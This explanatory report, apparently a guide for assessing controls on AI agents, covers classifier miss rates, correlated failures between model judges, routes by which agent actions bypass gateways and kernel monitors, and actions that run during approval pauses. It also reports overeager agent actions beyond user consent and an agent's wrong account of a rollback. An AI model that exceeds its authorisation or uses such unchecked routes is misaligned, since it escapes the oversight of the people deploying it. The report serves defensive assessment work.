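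The same problem affects models that review agents. Anthropic's auto-mode classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented.

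**Judges built on the same model.** Anthropic says the auto-mode classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so one Claude model was supervising another. The classifier has its own instructions and reads different text, so it is more than a self-check, but related models may make the same mistakes. Baracaldo advises against using a model to guard itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider. In the paper's tests, a judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same wrong answer.

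A control that uses a model as a judge can also depend on the code around it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model rewrote the instructions that a second model, the judge, used to rate software. In an early prototype, the first model replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the harness silently filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the broken instructions as an improvement. Wahi's remedy was to let mechanical checks overrule a model's approval, but never the reverse. The assessor should find out what the code does when a judge returns nothing usable.

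**Rules that a model wrote.** Conseca, a research system that Baracaldo discusses, has a model write a policy for each task and uses deterministic code to enforce it. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, similarly loaded model-written permissions into AC4A, a permission system that then allowed or blocked each action. In both cases code applies the rule, but the model determines how much the rule allows. If the model writes a permission to email any address, the code will allow an email to an attacker.

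The assessment of a model-written rule depends on when the model wrote it. If a model drafted the rule and a person then reviewed and froze it, the assessor can treat it as an ordinary code rule and keep the review as evidence. If the model writes a new rule for every task after reading untrusted text, an attacker may be able to influence the rule, so the worst-output test has to include the most permissive rule the model could write.

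### How often people and classifiers catch a bad action

When a person or a second model makes the decisions, the assessor also needs to know how often those decisions are right. The best-known figures are those Anthropic has published for Claude Code.

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't measure how often users approve commands they should reject, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. The rates alone therefore don't show that human approval doesn't work, although people often quote them as evidence of that. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, which suggests that they do say no to some kinds of question.

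The August 2026 article reports a more informative experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and the comparison comes from the company that sells auto mode.

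Results for auto mode vary a great deal with the test.

| Test of auto mode | Cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions, from Anthropic's own sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the classifier | Not published | 7% |

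The often-quoted figure of about 83% caught comes from the first row. An "overeager" action goes beyond what the user authorised while the agent is trying to help. The 17% miss rate is about nine misses in only 52 cases, with a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any actions that nobody noticed.

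Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in an independent test of 128 ambiguous permission scenarios. The account is second-hand, and some of the risky changes were file edits that never reach the classifier. It is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it suggests that performance could be much worse when the limits of the user's permission are unclear.

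Anthropic's own analysis also suggests that the classifier is weak at judging permission. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. *Ajar* reports that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction for the call was in the user's message. The classifier therefore offers little protection when an attacker tricks an employee into pasting a harmful prompt.

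A change to default settings can also change what enforces a control. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, unless a setting overrides this or auto mode is unavailable. If a company relied on the old default and then updated the software, a second model may now enforce a control that a person used to enforce, without anyone having decided to make that change. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

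### Why two checks can fail together

Deployers often put one check behind another and multiply the miss rates. If two checks each miss 5% of harmful actions, the combined miss rate comes out as 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or one in 400. This is correct only if the checks fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other will miss.

Reliability engineers use a number called the beta factor, β, for the share of each check's failures that come from a common cause and affect both. If each check misses a share *p* of harmful actions, the chance that both miss is approximately:

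βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers the shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If a fifth of each check's failures are shared, the result is 0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)² = 0.0116, or about 1.2%. That is nearly five times the figure for independent checks.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Harmful actions that pass both checks | Per 10,000 harmful actions |
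|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.70% | 70 |
| 0.2 | 1.16% | 116 |
| 0.5 | 2.56% | 256 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this overlap for checks on agent actions. He gave four model judges and a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a check should block. Two judges each missed 10.5% of those 560, and 5.2% were missed by both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. This corresponds to a β of about 0.46 in the formula above. The fixed rules alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

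This supports combining checks from different classes, with some caution. Nobody in the study was adapting attacks to get past the checks, and developers had already tuned the rules on most of the actions. On a separate set of 189 actions that the rules didn't target, they missed 52.9% of what they should have blocked. Their failures also overlapped much more with the judges', so a code-enforced check can still miss the same actions as a model.

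Yang also found that a check's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions, yet it caught nine misses across the four possible groups of three judges. These figures count a referral to a human as a miss. When Yang counted referrals as catches, five of his conclusions reversed, so the assessor should confirm that someone answers the referrals.

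Using models from different companies doesn't stop them from making the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

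Larger panels have the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, the nine together carried as much information as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of ten judges was worth about 3.5 independent ones. Neither study tested agent actions, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, so the exact numbers may not apply to agent actions.

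Researchers disagree about why checks miss the same cases. One explanation is shared training, and another is that some cases are hard for any model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of defences built around one model, attributed 71% of the association between failures to the difficulty of the case. Yang's estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method. Kohli, who measured lost accuracy instead, attributed only 7% of it to difficulty on his main dataset. If difficulty is a large part of the cause, a judge from another provider will still miss many of the same cases. A check that doesn't have to understand the case may do better. For example, a limit of 20 deletions an hour blocks the twenty-first even if it looks reasonable.

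People and models can also fail on the same cases. In Anthropic's tester study, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If the failures had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16. Combining the testers' decisions with auto mode's would have cut the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. A reviewer who saw a few difficult cases a day might do better, but the study didn't test that.

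To measure the overlap, the assessor runs both checks on the same harmful test actions and counts those that get past both. Until then, the assessor should record a range in the register for the share that would get past both. If each check misses 5% of harmful actions, that range is from 0.25%, if their failures are independent, to 5%, if they always fail together.

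## Which of the agent's actions does a control reach?

A code-enforced control checks only the actions that pass through the place where it runs, so it can apply its rule perfectly and still protect little. The refund limit described earlier was independent of the model, but the agent could also send money through a payments tool that had no limit.

Coverage is the share of the agent's possible routes to action that pass through a control's checkpoint. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial, call full coverage "complete mediation" and define it this way: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They extend the principle to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Months of clean logs are weak evidence of coverage because, as they also warn, normal use rarely includes attempts to take an unwanted path and so rarely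 reveals one.

Security engineers call a mechanism that meets this standard a reference monitor. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, reproduced from the control catalogue of NIST, the US standards body, requires the monitor to be "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing". An auditor can check a mechanism against these three conditions. The catalogue's low, moderate and high baselines all omit this control, so a company has to choose to add it.

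Claims of complete mediation, meaning that a control checks every action, are easy to get wrong. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an experimental operating system that checks an agent's tool calls in its kernel, the core program that handles files, processes and network connections. In the paper's first version, Son claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system went through the check. After rebuilding the test, Son counted 59 paths, found that 43 went through the check, and withdrew the claim. Ten of the other 16 need no check, because they only read harmless information or touch no protected resource. The remaining six reach real resources unchecked. Coverage is 73% of all 59 paths, or 88% if the ten harmless ones are excluded, so a coverage figure should state which paths it includes.

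### Fifteen routes and eight placements

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) present a tool that measures coverage against an independent record. They first listed the routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. Several involve a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents over a shared protocol.

| Family | Routes |
|---|---|
| Inside the harness | A tool changes only memory; a tool works directly on files or network connections |
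| Started programs | A program finishes within the tool call; a program keeps running afterwards |
| Network | A direct outbound connection; a connection through a helper on the same machine |
| Remote tool server | A tool call over HTTP, the web's protocol |
| Local tool server | A call through the server's standard input and output; a call through another local channel |
| Nested call | A tool calls a tool server itself |
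| Delegation | The agent hands work to another agent |
| Deferred work | The agent submits a task to a scheduler or background service |
| Outside tool calls | The harness acts on the model's text directly; it sends the server a request other than a tool call; the server sends a request back |

The researchers drew up the list from real harnesses and refined it with two AI models. It is useful, but nobody has shown that it is complete.

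They then worked out what would happen on each route under eight placements of a control. An action is "checked" if it crosses the control's checking point, "bypassed" if it doesn't and nothing blocks it, and "prevented" if something outside the control's policy, such as a general block on network traffic, stops it. Some outcomes depend on how the deployer connects the parts. The counts below are out of 15 routes.

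| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Depends | Bypassed | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | Nothing |
| Gateway for HTTP tool calls | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 | Content and metadata of the requests it relays |
| Same gateway, direct outbound traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | As above |
| Same again, local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | As above |
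| Harness's own permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Tool name, arguments, session |
| Harness permissions plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Both kinds of information |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Argument values |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 | File paths, network addresses, process history |

The row for harness permissions plus a gateway seems to slightly understate how much these controls reach. It lists nested calls and requests other than tool calls as bypassing them, although a gateway alone can check both in some set-ups.

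Five routes bypass every placement below the kernel: direct file and network operations by a tool inside the harness, local helpers, deferred work, programs that outlive their tool call, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Adding a gateway to the harness's permissions gives the deployer more information about calls that are already checked, but closes none of the five routes. Toyoda and colleagues also classified existing products, mostly from documentation, and found that most use the placements with narrower coverage.

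### What the test runs found

To test a real control, the tool runs a fixed script of 15 actions, with no model involved. Seven are tool calls, and the other eight write files, start programs, open network connections or access credentials. Together, the actions exercise only four of the 15 routes.

Before each run, the tool sends an action that the policy must deny, and waits for both the refusal and its log entry. Without this step, a control that hadn't finished starting would look like one with no coverage. The tool then compares the control's decision log with the record of a separate sensor in the kernel. If the sensor recorded an action and the control has no decision for it, the action bypassed the control. If the control logged a denial, the tool checks that the sensor didn't record the action.

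Of the 15 actions, harness permissions and a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checked all seven tool calls, and the other eight actions took effect unchecked. The kernel control described in *ActPlane* (2026) checked seven of those eight, allowing six and stopping one. It missed one network message and all seven tool calls.

The kernel control missed them because it inspects only the kernel events its developers attached a hook to. Toyoda and colleagues treat this result as consistent with their derivation, but their table lists the kernel as checking both kinds of tool call in the script. It is safer to read 13 routes as the maximum for any kernel control, and seven actions as the result for this version of one product. The two set-ups checked 14 of the 15 actions between them, although the researchers ran them separately.

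The findings for the other 11 routes come from analysis alone. No model took part in the runs, so they can't show how often a working agent would use each route. They also didn't test whether the controls made correct decisions, so a gateway that allows everything gets the same coverage as a strict one.

### More actions, less context

Suppose the customer-records agent deletes record 4471. A gateway can check the tool's name and the record number against a policy. In the kernel, the same action may appear only as a program connecting to the database's address. A kernel control reaches more actions, but it has less information to judge them by, and it must distinguish the agent's activity from that of every other program on the machine.

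*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor at the system's boundary and explains that such a low-level monitor can only approximate where data came from and what the user intended. If it has to allow or refuse each action immediately, it will either refuse legitimate work or let some attacks through. *Kairos* therefore favours holding the agent's outward effects in a staging area and validating them before release.

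Other designs bring a model back into the decision to add context. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. It uses fixed rules for common calls and a language model for the rest, which the model decides from the task and the tool call. The model can also extend one approval to everything beneath a resource, such as all the files in a folder. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about such remembered approvals. *ActPlane* lets agents declare the policies that the kernel enforces, so an assessor must check whether the agent's own model wrote the rule.

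Adding a model can greatly increase coverage. On Son's test set of 37 dangerous tool calls, the full system caught 30, but it caught only 10 without its model-based check. Son wrote and labelled the test set, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other systems. Wide coverage also doesn't make a control independent, so the register should record coverage and independence separately.

### Actions before and during a check

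A control can also miss actions because of when they happen. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that involved code running before the user had consented. In the most direct case, the software read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the trust prompt did not cover that step. Anthropic fixed the flaws by postponing the step until the user accepts the prompt.

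Approval steps can have a similar gap. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks with scripted workflows and no model. Five can pause for approval before an action, but in all five, another action in the same step could take effect while the person was still deciding. For example, the customer-records agent might propose a deletion and an email confirming it in the same step, and the email could go out while the deletion was still waiting for staff approval.

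Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows on one framework, LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled alongside an approval request ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same branch ran during the pause, nor did any of the 331 scheduled for later steps on other branches. The gap was therefore predictable, and an assessor can test for it.

This matters only if models propose such combinations. On ten tasks Khan wrote to allow them, GPT-4o proposed them in 14% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, and one DeepSeek model in none. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time. Khan leaves open whether the behaviour is a bug or a design choice. Either way, the register should state that an approval covers only the action attached to it, unless a test shows that the whole run waits.

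### What an approved destination allows

In the Claude Cowork incident described earlier, the network filter covered the route that the user's files took but didn't protect them, because the address they were sent to was on the approved list.

Anthropic now suggests thinking of each entry on the list as a "capability grant", because approving an address makes every function there available. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Cowork can't work without Anthropic's service, but approving that service's address also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. To Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer's software, so the company put the new check inside Cowork's virtual machine, where it could tell whose session a request belonged to.

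An assessor should list what the agent can do at each approved address. A file-storage service approved for reading one folder may also accept uploads, share folders with outsiders or delete them. If the control checks only the address, all of these functions belong in the control's register entry.

One control can also reduce another's coverage. Cowork's virtual machine limits what the agent can reach, but it keeps out the monitoring software that companies run on employees' computers. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

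### Filling in the coverage column

Coverage becomes a tenth field in the control register. The assessor can fill it in as follows:

1. Take the outcome that the control protects and list every route by which the agent could affect it. The nine families above are a starting point. If the deployment lacks a route, note the evidence.
2. For each route, find where the control runs and predict whether the action will pass it. Include startup, parallel actions and the functions at each approved destination.
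3. In a test environment, send an action that the control must deny, and look for both the refusal and the log entry.
4. Use a script, not the model, to send a harmless test action along each route.
5. Compare the control's log with a record that the control doesn't write, such as the database's own log or a kernel sensor.
6. Enter each route as checked, bypassed, prevented or not tested.

SC Media calls this kind of test "control validation" because it checks whether a particular control holds at its boundary. Vulnerability testing instead checks whether an attack works, and an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the control.

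Suppose the company now has a gateway that holds every deletion until a staff member approves it. In a test, staff refuse the request, and the assessor finds four routes to a deletion.

| Route | Gateway's log | Database's log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-records tool | Held, then refused | No deletion | Checked |
| Local reporting tool | No entry | Test record deleted | Bypassed |
| Direct network connection | No entry | No connection, because the firewall blocked it | Prevented |
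| Overnight job scheduler | Not run | Not run | Not tested |

The entry would read: "Of four routes, one checked, one prevented, one bypassed (local reporting tool), one not tested (job scheduler); 29 September 2026." Naming the routes matters more than counting them, because a single open route may be enough to delete every record. The gateway fails the worst-output test for the outcome "no deletion without staff agreement" until someone closes the reporting tool's route and tests the scheduler's.

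The entry also needs a new test when the software around the agent changes. For example, Anthropic moved local tool servers out of Cowork's virtual machine, partly because they were hard to audit there, so the virtual machine no longer confines them. Operating-system updates can matter too, since the kernel control that Toyoda and colleagues tested failed to load on two other kernel versions they tried.

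Sometimes the deployer can block an action at the resource itself instead of controlling each route to it. None of the eight placements in the study is at the resource, but all four routes in the example end at the customer database. If every credential available on those routes lacks the right to delete, the database will reject the deletion whichever route the request takes.

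## How do auditors test controls, and what changes when a model enforces them?

Coverage is a measure of which actions reach a control. An assessor also needs to know whether the control makes the right decision, and whether it will still do so next year. Financial auditors have worked on both problems for decades, because a company's accounts depend on many small checks that nobody can watch all the time. One of their most detailed methods for testing software checks is in *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies.

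The standard covers controls over financial reporting. The £100 refund limit could fall under it, because refunds affect the accounts, but the rule against deleting customer records usually wouldn't. An assessor can still use the standard's method to test both.

### Design and operation

Auditors test the design of a control separately from its operation. To test the design, they check whether the control would achieve its objective if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed. To test its operation, they check whether it works that way in practice.

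The refund limit has a design deficiency. Its code worked as the developer intended, but it checked each refund separately while the policy applied to the total, so repeating the same test wouldn't help.

The approval sentence in the customer-records agent's prompt has a deficiency in operation. Staff would decide on every deletion if the model always asked first, but according to the logs, it asked in only 58 of 60 cases. An auditor could also argue that the design was poor, since only the model's compliance prevented a deletion without approval. Better wording may make the model ask more reliably, but correcting the design requires moving the approval into the harness.

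Two misses don't automatically make the control ineffective, because the PCAOB doesn't require a control to work perfectly every time. Auditors assess whether there is a reasonable possibility of failure and how large the resulting error could be, even if no error has happened yet. Another control can compensate for the weakness if it is precise enough. The nightly backup compensates only in part, because it loses that day's changes.

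Auditors also can't infer that a control works because the accounts contain no errors. They have to test the control directly.

### Four kinds of evidence

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Refund limit in code | Approval sentence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry: ask people how the control works | Ask the tool's developer | Ask the staff who use the agent |
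| Observation: watch it in use | Watch an employee process refunds | Watch an employee request deletions |
| Inspection: read documents, settings and records | Read the tool's code and the payment log | Read the prompt and the logs of past deletions |
| Reperformance: carry out the control again | Send a refund of £100.01 and check that the tool rejects it | Request many test deletions and count how often the model asks first |

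Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Asking the agent whether it follows its rules is an even weaker form of inquiry, since the Replit agent was wrong about whether a rollback would work, which was easy to check.

An auditor learns less from inspection and reperformance when a model enforces the rule. By reading the refund tool's code, the auditor can work out what it will do with any amount, but reading the prompt shows only what the deployer wanted. Repeating a refund gives the same result because the code is fixed. When the auditor repeats a deletion request, the model makes a new decision that may differ from the last, so a single pass is only one observation of its behaviour.

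Auditors often combine the four tests in a walkthrough. They follow one transaction from its origin to the company's records, using the same systems as the staff, and question people at each important step. For the customer-records agent, a walkthrough could follow the message about Ana Ruiz through the context, the tool call and the credential to the database's log. An auditor who asked at each step what would stop an unapproved deletion would find that the approval depends on the model.

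The riskier the control, the more evidence the auditor needs. The PCAOB generally expects automated controls to carry less risk than those that rely on a person, provided the IT controls around them work. It also tells auditors to consider how complex a control is and how much judgement it involves. These factors conflict for a model-enforced control, which runs without a person but makes a judgement every time. The reason to trust automation is that software reliably does the same thing each time, so the judgement should count for more here. Listing a model-enforced control as "automated" in a register therefore doesn't justify testing it less.

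The PCAOB tells auditors not to use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are. By that standard, the developer who wrote the prompt shouldn't be the only person to test it.

### Controls that support other controls

To auditors, an application control is a check inside a particular program, such as the refund limit. General IT controls apply to the systems around that program, and cover who can access programs, who can change them and how the computers run.

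An application control is only as reliable as the general controls behind it. If any developer can change the refund limit from £100 to £10,000 without a review, a test of the limit on Monday is weak evidence that it still works on Friday. If every change needs a second person's approval and leaves a record, the auditor has some reason to believe that Monday's result still holds.

An agent needs general controls over its system prompt, tool permissions, harness settings and the name of the model it requests. When the model enforces a control, the prompt contains the rule. Yet a company with strict procedures for changing code may let anyone on the support team edit the prompt, because it looks like ordinary text.

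### When an auditor may rely on an earlier test

Appendix B of AS 2201 describes a strategy called benchmarking, which lets an auditor avoid repeating the same test of an automated control every year. The argument has four premises:

1. The control is entirely automated, so it generally doesn't break down through human failure.
2. The auditor has tested it before, which sets a baseline.
3. The general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective, and the auditor continues to test them.
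4. The auditor verifies that the control hasn't changed since the baseline.

If all four hold, the auditor may conclude that the control is still effective without repeating the earlier tests of its operation. The PCAOB doesn't state it explicitly, but this reasoning also assumes that an unchanged program treats the same input the same way. That is nearly always true of ordinary business software.

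Suppose an auditor tests the refund tool in March 2026. The tool accepts £100 and rejects £100.01. The auditor records a hash of the tool's code and the limit in its settings. In March 2027, the auditor tests the company's controls over changes and access, then compares the hash and the limit with last year's. If nothing has changed, the auditor can keep the old result and spend the time elsewhere.

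The settings need checking because a program can stay the same while the data it relies on changes. The PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest from a table of rates. If somebody enters a wrong rate, the unchanged program calculates the wrong interest.

Benchmarking suits some programs better than others. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider:

- how closely they can match the control to a defined program
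- how often the application changes
- whether they can get a reliable report of when the programs in use were compiled, meaning converted from source code into runnable form

Purchased software can be especially suitable if the vendor doesn't let customers read or modify its source code, because a change is then unlikely.

Auditors need to renew the baseline from time to time. The PCAOB sets no fixed interval, but Protiviti (2022), a consultancy, describes three years as generally appropriate and recommends a new baseline after significant configuration changes. A new baseline may also be necessary when the business changes, even if the program doesn't. The PCAOB gives the example of a control whose developer assumed that a file would contain only positive amounts. The control stops working once staff begin to post negative amounts.

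### Which premises fail for a model-enforced control

The table applies the same argument to the approval sentence. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine its output.

| Premise | Refund limit in code | Approval sentence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The control doesn't fail the way people do | Holds | Fails, because the model can misread the rule, lose it or accept a bad argument for ignoring it |
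| The same input gets the same result | Holds | Fails, because output varies between runs |
| The control matches a defined program | The tool's code and settings | Only loosely: the weights, the prompt, the harness and everything else in the context that day |
| The company controls changes to the program | Holds if its change reviews work | Holds for the prompt and harness, but the provider controls the model |
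| The auditor can verify that nothing changed | Compare hashes and settings | Possible for the prompt and harness, but the auditor must rely on the provider for the model |

A small experiment shows that two runs of an unchanged system can produce different results. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, gave one model the same 150 maths problems ten times, with the same prompt and settings. The temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, was 0.7. Accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, a difference of seven problems. In ten of the 45 pairs of runs, the scores differed by at least three percentage points, which someone could easily mistake for a real change in the model. The experiment comes from a software company's blog and didn't test a control, so the size of the variation may not apply to approvals.

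Lowering the temperature can reduce this variation, but the argument would fail even if the variation disappeared, because auditors rely on a rule they can read as well as on repeatability. The refund tool's code compares a number with 100, so an auditor can read it and know how it treats amounts that nobody has tested. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way. A model that always asks before acting on "delete record 4471" might never ask before acting on "clear out Ana's old entry".

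When a company installs a vendor's software on its own computers, closed source code supports benchmarking because it makes changes to the company's copy less likely. A hosted model is just as closed to the company, but the provider can change it on its own servers, so the lack of access undermines benchmarking.

A contract may offer a customer little protection against a vendor's changes to its AI. In PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*, Alexander Boyd, a lawyer at Polsinelli, warns that a vendor can add AI features or switch the underlying model under a contract written before those features existed. The customer's own change log would not record these changes.

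### What a fixed snapshot and repeated tests restore

A deployer can answer part of this objection by requesting a snapshot instead of an alias, recording hashes of the prompt and harness settings, and running each test many times. The snapshot defines more precisely which program the auditor is testing. Repeated tests don't guarantee identical results, but they give an estimate of how often the model fails, and that rate can be stable even when individual results vary.

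This reply is sound but incomplete. Auditors already accept this kind of evidence for controls that people carry out. They examine several cases because no single case shows how a person will act next time. A model-enforced control is more like these manual controls than like the refund limit, so an assessor should test it the same way, with fresh samples spread over the period.

Two misses in 60 deletions are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.4% to 12% (95% confidence interval). That range applies only to requests like those in the logs. An attacker chooses requests that the model handles badly, and a long conversation may push the instruction out of the context.

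The deployer also has to trust the provider to keep the snapshot fixed. It can hash the prompt to produce its own evidence, but it relies on the provider to report the model version accurately in each response. Even if the snapshot never changes, the provider may eventually retire it.

So an assessor can carry forward a narrow conclusion, such as "With this snapshot, prompt and harness, the model asked before 58 of 60 ordinary deletions." This helps estimate routine errors, but it is no reason to change the result of the worst-output test, which assumes the model has already failed to ask.

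Many controls have parts that auditors need to test in different ways. If the company builds the approval into the harness, an auditor can benchmark the code that holds each deletion, but still has to sample the decisions that staff make. With a classifier, the auditor can also benchmark the code that blocks actions above a set risk score, but has to test the scores repeatedly. Splitting a control this way limits the expensive testing to the parts that vary.

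### What a supplier's audit report covers

A company that asks a supplier for evidence will often receive a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants defines these reports, and independent accountants prepare them. SOC 1 reports cover controls relevant to customers' financial reporting. SOC 2 reports cover security and, where the supplier chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

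Each comes in two types. In a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report adds tests of how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months. A SOC logo on a supplier's website doesn't show which type of report the supplier has. For audits of financial reporting, the PCAOB states that a report without tests of operation provides no evidence of operating effectiveness.

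The supplier usually depends on other suppliers. Suppose a company buys its support agent from a vendor, which sends every request to a separate model provider. The vendor's report can treat that provider in two ways. Under the carve-out method, the vendor names the provider and describes its service, but leaves the provider's controls out of the description and the tests. Under the inclusive method, the report also covers the provider's relevant controls, which requires the provider's cooperation.

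With a carve-out, the vendor lists the controls it assumes the provider operates. A report can also list complementary user entity controls, which the customer must operate for the vendor's controls to achieve their objectives. For an agent, these might include limiting the rights of the account it uses and reviewing its logs. If nobody at the customer does this, a clean report is falsely reassuring. The PCAOB tells auditors to check whether the customer is applying such controls.

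Auditors should also compare the report's period, scope and results with what they need to know. Suppose the vendor's Type 2 report covers January to June 2026 and carves out the model provider. In August the provider points its alias at a new version, and the customer assesses its controls on 30 September. The report predates the new version and, because of the carve-out, didn't cover the old one either. If a long time has passed since the tests, the PCAOB expects auditors to ask what has changed at the supplier. They may need more evidence, which they can get by visiting the supplier, requesting further tests or repeating a sample of its work.

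Even an inclusive report may not show how often a built-in safeguard fails, which is the most important question about it. Suppose the provider advertises a filter that stops its model from revealing card numbers. The accountant might test whether the provider restricts access to the filter's settings and reviews changes before release. Those tests give evidence about general controls, but to learn how often the filter misses a card number, somebody has to send it card numbers in many forms and count the failures. The assessor should check whether the report lists such a test, and shouldn't assume that "safeguards reviewed" means that anyone measured them.

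### Inherited, hybrid and system-specific controls

NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, divides responsibility another way. A system inherits a control when someone outside it provides the protection, as when several applications share one building's locks. A system-specific control belongs to a single system. With a hybrid control, the system inherits one part and its own operator must supply the other.

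| Provider or deployer measure | Likely category | What the deployer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Locks and guards at the provider's data centre | Inherited | Obtain evidence, such as a SOC 2 Type 2 report |
| Provider's filter on every response, with fixed settings | Inherited | Confirm that it runs on the deployer's service, and measure its misses |
| Provider's filter with adjustable settings | Hybrid | Choose the settings, control changes to them and test the result |
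| Model's trained refusal to take a harmful action | Hybrid | Test it with the deployer's own prompt, tools and context |
| £100 limit in the deployer's refund tool | System-specific | Everything |

The deployer inherits a model's refusal training from the provider, but has to produce its own evidence about whether the model refuses, because its behaviour also depends on the deployer's prompt and tools. The provider may have tested refusals in a chat window, where the model could only answer questions, while the deployer's agent can issue refunds.

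Inheritance also spreads failures. If six agents rely on the same provider's filter, a faulty update affects all six, so each register entry should name the source of any inherited control.

### Current guidance and whom it binds

US bank regulators have their own approach to testing, called model risk management, which developed around statistical models such as credit scores. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on it. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, makes the same exclusion in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

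The guidance also excludes rule-based software that isn't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. So if a bank ran the refund agent, the guidance would cover neither the language model nor the £100 limit, though it would probably cover a statistical fraud score that the refund tool used. An assessor who followed only this guidance would miss most of the controls in the register.

Banks still have to manage the excluded tools. The same footnote refers them to their broader risk management and governance practices, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell also concludes that general expectations apply to these tools. For the models it covers, the guidance creates no enforceable standards. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to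 matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

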